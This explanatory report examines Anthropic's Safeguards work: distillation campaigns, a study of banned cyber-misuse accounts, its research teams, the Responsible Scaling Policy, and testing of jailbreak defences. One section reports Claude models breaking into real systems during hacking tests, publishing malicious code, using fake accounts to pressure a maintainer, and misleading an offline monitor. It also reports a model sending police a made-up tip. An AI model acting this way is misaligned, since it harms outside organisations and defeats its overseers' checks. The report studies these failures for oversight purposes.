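Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's answers, and it is a normal practice. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. The companies it accuses got access through resellers that use false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. Their distillation therefore involves fraud as well as copying Claude's abilities without its protections.

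Anthropic first accused Chinese companies of this in February 2026. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven of them and published figures for five. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, with "May to July" counted as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
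| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. As a result, Anthropic received confidential material from people who had never chosen to use Claude, including login details for a Russian government database. Of the other two companies, SenseTime allegedly bought conversations from resellers, and MiniMax allegedly got them through a reseller it had set up behind a shell company.

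Alibaba's campaign, which targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, was the largest that Anthropic has measured. Each request included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. Alibaba used the results to help train three versions of its Qwen models. Its staff also used Claude to help build their training systems and to research new model designs.

Anthropic doesn't describe how it first noticed the campaign. It generally looks for irregular account activity, then traces groups of accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning accounts one at a time. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

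The timing raises questions about how well the early response worked. On June 10, Anthropic sent two US senators a letter about the campaign. The letter covered April 22 to June 5 and almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date*. If the later total of 151 million for May to July counts the same campaign in the same way, at least 122 million exchanges took place after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day over eight weeks. That is more than three times the earlier rate. Either the campaign grew rapidly after Anthropic discovered it, or Anthropic later realized that much more of its traffic came from Alibaba.

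Anthropic has since made Claude harder to copy. Besides using distillation classifiers, it now has Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Since Fable 5.1, it has also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. Such edits are a common way to trick the model into revealing that reasoning. Accounts that show signs of reselling may have to verify their identity.

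Anthropic hasn't published the evidence that connects the accounts to Alibaba, or explained how it knows which Qwen models the transcripts helped to train. It also gives no estimate of how much Qwen improved. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, lists a denial by Alibaba on June 25, but it is a weak source for the company's position.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show how common a type of misuse is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is more systematic and examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It appeared on the blog of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities.

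The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

The score adds these parts together, although traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Suppose a curious beginner with no bad intentions gets Claude to write a program that spreads from computer to computer. If intent counts as zero, multiplying makes the whole risk zero, while adding still gives a substantial score. The researchers wanted to notice such cases. The disadvantage is that the score can't be read as the chance that an attack will succeed, because it measures how worrying the use of AI is.

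Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used Claude for preparatory work such as writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

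The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002, the group behind the November 2025 campaign, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group was unusual because it had built software that let Claude carry out many steps in sequence. The ATT&CK catalog has no entry for this, and Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE.

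Some press coverage misread the study. The article *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) treats the 67% as a share of all the accounts Anthropic banned for policy violations. The study covered only accounts that were banned for cyber misuse and had enough detail to analyze. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, so even if all 832 accounts in the study had come from those six months, they would be less than 0.06% of the total. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* kept Anthropic's warning that the accounts were a subset.

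### Did attackers become more dangerous?

In the study, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could produce the whole increase. In this invented example, the same number of attackers are active in each half of the year, and the only change is that Anthropic gets better at finding the riskier ones.

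| | Active in each half | Found in first half | Found in second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Medium or higher risk | 400 | 100 | 256 |
| Share with medium or higher risk | 33% | 33% | 56% |

Anthropic was developing its extortion classifier by August 2025, near the end of the study's first half, and improved its cyber classifiers after discovering GTG-1002 in September. Both changes would mostly have affected the second half. The risk score also uses information from the classifiers, so a better classifier might raise an account's score as well as help Anthropic find the account.

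Guru and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the techniques changed too. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. People seem to have used Claude more often after breaking in. But classifiers designed to catch live intrusions would find more of these techniques, so this shift may also reflect a change in detection rather than in how people used Claude.

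I think a real increase is still quite likely, since the models improved a lot during the year and the case studies also point to one, but we can't tell from the study how large it was. Anthropic could get a better estimate by running the same classifiers on random samples of conversations from both periods and scoring the results the same way. The data also doesn't support the separate claim that the number of attackers is growing, because the researchers chose accounts by how much detail was available.

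### Criticisms and outside confirmation

The same selection problem affects the threat reports, though Anthropic has become more careful about it. In its first report, Anthropic called its examples representative of broader patterns, while in September 2026 it warned that they weren't typical. Readers can still miss the warning when news outlets quote the report. Anthropic wrote that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations "described in this report". WDEZ, a radio station's website that carried a news agency story, replaced those words with an ellipsis, which makes the sentence sound like a finding about cyberattacks in general.

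Threat reports reasonably concentrate on unusual cases, since defenders most need to hear about new methods. Anthropic could also publish basic totals without helping attackers, such as how many investigations it opened and how many confirmed serious misuse. It came close once, in biology, with a count that gives a better sense of proportion than the five detailed biology cases. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

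The November 2025 report drew a more technical criticism. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent security researchers disputed the claim that the attack involved unprecedented automation. The report contained no internet addresses, malware samples or other technical traces that the researchers could compare with their own records. A mistake about the attack's speed added to the criticism. Anthropic's blog post with the same title as the report (2025) originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

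Anthropic's own account partly supports the skeptics, because Claude invented results and the attackers relied mostly on existing open-source tools. The company says the new element was how Claude coordinated these tools with little human help. Outsiders can't test that claim without the conversation records. The September 2026 report provides much better technical evidence, including domains, network addresses or other identifying details for many of the groups, which security companies can look for in their own data.

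Several of Anthropic's cases also match what others found. Microsoft's work on the hotel attacks is the best example. All Eyes on Wagner had independently identified people in the Central African operation, and in 2023 Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, had described a similar product from the surveillance company S2T. In each case the outside evidence concerns the group or its methods, but only Anthropic can see what the group did with Claude.

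The distillation cases have the weakest outside support and the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic is accusing companies that compete with it, often at lower prices, and has used the accusations to argue for tighter US export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the reaction to the first accusations in February was notably skeptical, and that commentators pointed to high-profile accusations against Anthropic.

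Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the accusations false. OpenAI has complained about similar activity since early 2025, and Google has also reported it, though both have the same interest. The fake accounts and stolen keys would be a legitimate concern for Safeguards even if the copied models were harmless. But nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed the number of exchanges or which laboratories were responsible. Anthropic could let an independent auditor check both without publishing its detection methods.

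## How Safeguards works with Anthropic's research teams

Safeguards depends on research for many of its tools, including constitutional classifiers and Clio. Some of the researchers who develop these tools work in Safeguards, while others belong to teams that study how to train Claude, what it can do and how it affects people.

### The Safeguards Research Team

Anthropic announced the Safeguards Research Team in early 2025, after publishing its first constitutional classifiers. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the classifier paper, led the team. Its nine other members included Meg Tong, the paper's second author, and Ted Sumers, who had worked on hierarchical summarization.

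The team planned to study jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and monitoring. The monitoring was meant to cover both misuse, where a user asks for harm, and misalignment, where a model causes harm against its user's wishes. Anthropic published the announcement on its Alignment Science Blog, whose readers mostly care about misalignment, and invited them to apply.

The researchers also said that because the wider Safeguards organization runs the live systems and maintains the rules for users, it could quickly show them whether their methods worked and give them experience of putting safety techniques into production. In return, the researchers would help Safeguards decide which threats to plan for and spot early signs of misalignment.

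Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*, an undated job advertisement, places the team inside the "broader safeguards organization", although the announcement describes a "close collaboration" with Safeguards, which might suggest a separate team. The advertisement lists Interpretability, Fine-Tuning, the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science as partners.

Some of the projects in the advertisement treat the model itself as the adversary, which a trust and safety team at a video site would have no reason to do. In one, researchers train a language model to get around Anthropic's protections and measure how often it succeeds. Another involves AI debate, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can evaluate their claims more easily.

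### How the classifiers reached production

The constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case of research that became a working protection. In the second generation, the researchers aimed to reduce the compute overhead, false positives and weaknesses of the first.

The author list of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the second generation, shows who did the work. Only four of its 29 authors appear on the research team's 2025 member list:

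- Jerry Wei led the work on the exchange classifier and the cascade.
- Alwin Peng gave Wei substantial help.
- Giulio Zhou red-teamed the classifiers with Logan Howard.
- Sharma helped supervise the project and wrote most of the paper.

Hoagy Cunningham, who led development of the probe's methods, isn't on the 2025 list but may have joined later. Fourteen authors worked on infrastructure, and another helped monitor the classifiers on real traffic. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, a leader of its alignment research, gave high-level guidance.

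The paper doesn't list the authors' teams, so we can't tell how many of the engineers belonged to Safeguards. About half the authors worked on infrastructure, which suggests that getting the system to run reliably took a great deal of work beyond the original idea.

Outsiders may also read about a protection some time after Safeguards has started using it. Orr mentioned in a 2025 recruiting post that probes were running on every exchange with Opus, months before the paper explained how Anthropic's probes work.

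### Safeguards Labs

By 2026, Anthropic was also hiring for Safeguards Labs, a small new team that tests ideas before other Safeguards teams adopt them. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* describes a team with roughly three researchers for each software engineer. Team members choose their own projects and decide when to hand them over or abandon them.

Labs looks for new ways to detect misuse, identify malicious accounts and organizations, and train Claude to avoid dangerous behavior without refusing too much. It first tests ideas on stored data and small parts of live traffic. If one works, another Safeguards team turns it into a production system and runs it.

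Testing a new detector on a small share of traffic first keeps the false alarms few enough for people to read. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges. Running it on 10 million exchanges a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily, while a trial on 1% of that traffic would produce about 100.

A small trial is much less useful for finding out what the detector misses. If 200 of the 10 million exchanges were real attacks, the 1% sample would contain about two. Stored conversations from accounts Anthropic has banned would provide more examples, but only of attacks it already knows how to find.

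The advertisement doesn't explain how Labs relates to the Safeguards Research Team, although their work clearly overlaps. Labs seems to focus more on accounts and patterns of abuse, while the research team's published work is mostly about jailbreaks and monitoring.

### What other research teams contribute

Three teams outside Safeguards are especially relevant to its work.

| Team | What it gives Safeguards | What it gets from Safeguards |
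| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment training | A model that handles many harmful requests well by itself | Rules, expert advice and examples of harmful answers |
| Societal Impacts | Methods for studying how people use Claude, such as Clio | Experience of using Clio against coordinated abuse |
| Frontier Red Team | Measurements of what models can do, including in hacking | Evidence of what real attackers do |

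Safeguards' link with alignment training is the best documented. Anthropic lists this training under its Alignment team, which develops the data and training environments that make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, and also tries to design Claude's ideal character. Anthropic wrote in a job advertisement for a head of policy design that Safeguards is responsible for planning how policies, detection and product features should complement what the model learns in training.

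In conversations about self-harm, for example, Claude's training largely determines how it talks to the person, while Safeguards provides the policy and any system that detects the risk.

There is less evidence about how Safeguards works with the Societal Impacts team. Anthropic says the team studies how AI affects people individually and collectively, and Clio is the only clear example of a tool the team shares with Safeguards.

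The Frontier Red Team tests what models can do and tries to anticipate what they will be able to do next. Safeguards can use the team's results to decide which abilities need protection against misuse, and its own threat investigators can show which of those abilities criminals use. The study of 832 banned accounts, which Klein co-wrote for the Frontier Red Team's blog, combined both kinds of work.

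Researchers sometimes also move between teams. During a company-wide security effort that started in early April 2026, some moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) to safeguards and security work, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic doesn't say how many moved.

### Sharma's resignation

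Sharma announced his resignation in a letter he posted on X on February 9, 2026, according to Business Today (2026). He had worked at Anthropic since 2023. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma listed his work on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear, and on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He had also written an early AI safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

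The letter's main criticism of Anthropic is a short passage, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organization, and that people there constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most".

Sharma didn't name a decision, product or manager, or allege that anyone had weakened a protection or released an unsafe model. His warning that the world was "in peril" was about several connected crises, not just AI.

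Some news outlets were more specific than Sharma's letter. The Decoder connected the letter to Anthropic's fundraising from authoritarian governments and its work with the US Department of Defense and the software company Palantir. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that the safety team faced the pressures Sharma described, although the letter referred to the organization as a whole. Semafor's version suggests that someone was pressing safety researchers to compromise, but Sharma's wording could also describe ordinary commercial pressure across the company.

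Sharma led safety research at Anthropic for about a year, so he was in a good position to see how the company made tradeoffs. His letter is a reason to take concerns about commercial pressure seriously, but outsiders can't use it to check whether a particular decision was wrong.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly named a successor to Sharma. Wei and Ethan Perez supervised the 2026 classifier paper with Sharma, but that doesn't show that either took over. Anthropic may instead have reorganized the work, which the creation of Safeguards Labs makes more plausible.

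### How much does preventing misuse at one company help?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI doubt that Safeguards is the best place to work on them. The most useful public exchange on this is in the comments on Orr's post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*.

The main critic thought that most people qualified for these jobs could do more good elsewhere, for example on misalignment, because misuse through Anthropic's service is a small part of the danger. Orr replied that good protections at Anthropic put pressure on other companies. The critic estimated that freely downloadable models were 6 to 12 months behind the best ones at the time, and expected thieves to steal powerful models by default.

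To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of the risk of catastrophic misuse comes from open or stolen models, 14% from Anthropic's service and 56% from other companies' services. Perfect protections at Anthropic would remove at most 14% of the risk, and less if some attackers switched to another model. But if other companies copied the protections and halved the risk from their services, that would remove another 28% of the total, so most of the benefit would come from Anthropic's influence on its competitors.

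Orr's experience of this influence at Google DeepMind is firsthand evidence, although Orr was recruiting for Anthropic at the time. Google later developed similar methods in its work on probes for Gemini, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an OpenAI system that also runs a filter that takes little compute before a check that takes more. Neither example shows that Anthropic caused the other company to act.

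There is also evidence that good protections don't spread automatically. FAR.AI's tests in 2026 found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were much cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic banned the accounts of the operator of the covert platform for life scientists, who later took sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. This supports the critic's point about switching.

If open models reach the same level of ability within a year, Anthropic's protections mostly delay misuse. A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Developers can fix many software flaws in six months, but that is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the case for delay is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology.

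Another commenter valued safeguards work mainly for methods that might also help against misalignment. They thought someone at Safeguards who focused on such methods could contribute about as much as a thoughtful researcher on the Alignment Science team, but they still advised people who mainly cared about misalignment to join Alignment Science by default. The first commenter gave fairly similar career advice but thought much less of safeguards work.

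### When Claude attacked real systems during tests

In a series of incidents in 2026, Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those systems. The incidents made it possible to test whether protections against misuse also help against misalignment.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. AISI gave the model internet access on purpose.

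| Model | Who ran the test | What the model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | Anthropic | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realized the company was real |
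| Mythos 5 | AISI | Submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it |

The cybersecurity protections for ordinary customers were off in all these cases because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do, and the classifiers would have blocked the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models in the three incidents it covers still had their normal safety training.

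In these incidents the requests were legitimate, and the harm came from how Claude carried them out. Nobody was trying to harm the organizations that Claude attacked, so this wasn't misuse in the usual sense, which a classifier detects mainly by recognizing a harmful request.

### Who investigated the incidents

Anthropic's research teams, not Safeguards, published the investigations into the cybersecurity incidents. The Frontier Red Team published the first report on July 30, after Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. On September 9, the Alignment team published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident. Safeguards staff may have helped, but the reports don't describe a role for the organization.

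METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The initial agreement gave METR eight weeks and wide access to records and staff.

Anthropic and AISI each investigated the cybertesting incident. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also from Anthropic's Alignment team, reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended test in nine of 43 runs. AISI's analysis (2026), published alongside it, says that the most serious attempt caused no real-world harm.

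In July, Anthropic's first report described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September, the Alignment team had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had taken harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

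Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Replaying the incident this way is a better test than reading the model's explanations, which had misled Anthropic in July.

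### Would the usual protections have stopped Claude?

Anthropic also ran several protections on the records of the first three incidents to see whether they would have caught them.

| Protection | What it is for | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable and Opus 5 cyber classifiers | Stopping people from misusing Claude | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
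| Claude Code's auto mode | Stopping dangerous actions the user didn't intend | 66% of actions blocked | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | Finding sabotage and recklessness afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged after the model mentioned the harm | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

The cyber classifier results are good evidence that protections against misuse can also stop a misaligned model. The classifiers triggered on the instructions almost immediately, which would have ended even a safe exercise. But when the researchers tested only the model's actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

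The classifiers did well partly because the models' actions looked like hacking. A model that quietly falsified a company's accounts might not trigger a cyber classifier. Auto mode is designed for a wider range of unintended actions, but it mostly failed on the internal research model, possibly because auto mode was instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity.

The offline monitor failed on the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and treated as true the claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to 50%. AISI's red-teamers had similarly misled the constitutional classifiers with false information about the conversation. Work on one problem could therefore help with the other, though people usually mislead classifiers on purpose, and there is no evidence that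 Mythos 5 was trying to mislead the monitor.

Anthropic's search for further incidents also resembled its classifier cascade. A first scan looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as severe.

### Fixing the model and its surroundings

External protections could have contained these incidents, but the Alignment team also looked for causes in Claude's training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it couldn't complete a task legitimately. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable and alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two.

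It now considers this a mistake. In a later simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation deliberately encouraged bad behavior, so these rates don't show how often the models would cause harm in normal use. Removing the exercises probably explains only part of the difference between the models.

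Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, then end the task and alert a person. The monitors reliably caught the behavior in the earlier incidents, which is partly to be expected because Anthropic built them in response to those incidents. Anthropic also asked outside testers to isolate their environments, state clearly which systems a model may attack, and monitor each run as it happens.

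The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes further cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, including one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide. The Alignment team also lists that investigation among its work. IANS doesn't report whether customer-facing protections were active.

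Anthropic hasn't disclosed who is responsible for the new monitors. The Safeguards Research Team is an obvious candidate, since its original agenda included monitoring for misalignment. Some vetted customers still use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers that would have stopped these incidents. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for those customers.

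## The role of safeguards in decisions to release a model

Before Anthropic releases a powerful model, it has to judge whether its protections would stop people from using the model to cause a catastrophe. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how it does this. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in the RSP not to release a sufficiently dangerous model without matching protections. It now promises less about future models' protections and more about what it will publish.

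### The rule under version 2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) matched each capability threshold with required safeguards. The most important threshold for misuse was CBRN-3, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic could release such a model only with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model.

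If Anthropic couldn't show through testing that a model was clearly below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that a model would need ASL-3 protections before they were fully ready. The company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers or switching to a less capable model for one subject. If that wasn't possible, it had to withdraw the model. Fable 5's fallbacks, which came a year later, work similarly.

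The rule had an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

### The case for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, although it hadn't confirmed this. Anthropic argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its protections against misuse were good enough.

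The deployment standard required protections that were robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way of each. It rejected stricter interpretations that would have required it to guard against every path or stop every attack. No known protection could have met those requirements, so Anthropic's interpretation was reasonable. But Anthropic also wrote the standard and judged whether its protections met it.

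Anthropic developed the threat model with outside experts, including the consulting firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the main danger was a universal jailbreak that left Claude's abilities largely intact.

Besides Claude's safety training and the real-time constitutional classifiers, Anthropic had several other layers of defense against this:

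- More powerful classifiers looked for jailbreaks afterwards, when speed mattered less.
- Staff vetted customers who needed an exemption from the real-time classifiers.
- A bug bounty program paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks.
- Contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- If someone found a jailbreak, Anthropic could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days.

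These layers matter because Anthropic expected the real-time classifiers to fail sometimes. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, which would mean at most 6 to 12 days of a hypothetical 60-day weapons project. Having to wait for those days is a serious obstacle for someone who needs regular advice, since they can't ask about a failed experiment before it happens, but less of one for someone who can save up their questions.

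### The evidence that the protections worked

Some of the evidence came from the public test of February 2025. The four participants who got through all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. Successful jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers, which earned about 69% as many points in total across the eight questions as an unprotected model's answers.

That figure probably understates what a determined attacker could get, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company says the unprotected model consistently scored much higher, but on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, at 4.8 points against 4.4.

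Anthropic also tested the classifiers it was about to deploy by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the about 10,000 resulting examples. On a set of jailbreaks from earlier bug bounty testing, they scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

Another test measured how well Anthropic could respond to new jailbreaks. The researchers divided old red-teaming data by date, generated variations on the earlier attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes, although deployment could take days.

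In the most realistic experiment, Anthropic tested whether a jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups, and the jailbreak group did about as well as the people with only internet search.

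This result is encouraging, since the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. But with eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns that others may not reduce Claude's abilities as much.

### The gaps and the approval

Anthropic considered six other ways around its protections. An attacker might find a secret jailbreak, buy one, exploit a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model, use a copy that someone else had stolen, or piece together answers to harmless-looking questions. Anthropic judged each unlikely, mostly by reasoning rather than testing.

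It was open about several weaknesses in the argument:

- The large red-teaming exercises tested earlier classifiers. The ones it deployed were smaller and had to produce fewer false positives, so they might be easier to beat.
- The protections were weaker against threats that need only a little help from AI.
- They were also weaker against kinds of CBRN weapon that Anthropic hadn't focused on.

Anthropic did not publish the details of its threat models or its account of how the protections worked on other companies' platforms, so outsiders can't check them.

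Under version 2.2, staff sent the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the RSP. Those two decided whether the protections met the standard. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, but neither body had to approve it. The policy also called for feedback from inside and outside the company, but the published report doesn't record who reviewed it or when the two executives approved it.

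Version 2.2 took effect about a week before Opus 4's release. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to cover, while the previous version had excluded a narrower group. The change concerned theft rather than misuse, but it shows that Anthropic could relax a requirement shortly before having to meet it.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table uses the July 2026 wording of the thresholds.

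| If a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at ASL-3 or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new types | Apply protections of at least that strength to more kinds of request | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
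| Fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Improve red-teaming, monitor its own AI development and publish reviewed Risk Reports | Make the same argument for teams with the backing of leading states, and for its own employees |

For known weapons, Anthropic commits to classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This is one of the few promises in the policy that doesn't depend on other companies. The minimum is fairly low, because the newer classifiers seem considerably harder to beat than the original pair, and Anthropic could weaken its current system a lot and still keep the promise. Attackers also improve, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee how well the protections will work against future ones.

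Version 3 also removed the radiological and nuclear threshold and the reference to cyber operations. The Usage Policy still bans these kinds of misuse, but the RSP doesn't require a particular level of protection against them.

The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. It covers released models and any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic has to describe its protections, estimate the danger that remains, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. It also has to discuss any protections it has changed or suspended since the previous report.

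### The revisions since February

Anthropic has revised the policy at least four times since then. Anthropic's version history (2026) describes the first three revisions:

- Version 3.1, from April 2, clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate.
- Version 3.2, from April 29, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
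- Version 3.3, from May 26, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules on when Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, appears to be the latest version. Its text differs from version 3.0's in several ways that the version history doesn't mention, with mixed effects on accountability. Anthropic now has to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it previously promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 employees. Version 3.0 also required feedback from separate internal reviewers, while Anthropic now promises only to seek "comprehensive internal feedback".

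Anthropic told US regulators on November 10 that it had met the threshold for AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not think this particular model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The distinction affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The requirement applies if a Risk Report contains significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, it could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet.

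### The roadmap's goals for safeguards

Version 3 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. The table shows the goals for safeguards in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) as of October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
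| Write an internal report on how data retention could improve safeguards | Not shown on the current roadmap | Completed March 29, 2026, with no new goal |
| Develop red-teaming that beats the bug bounty program | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Still open |

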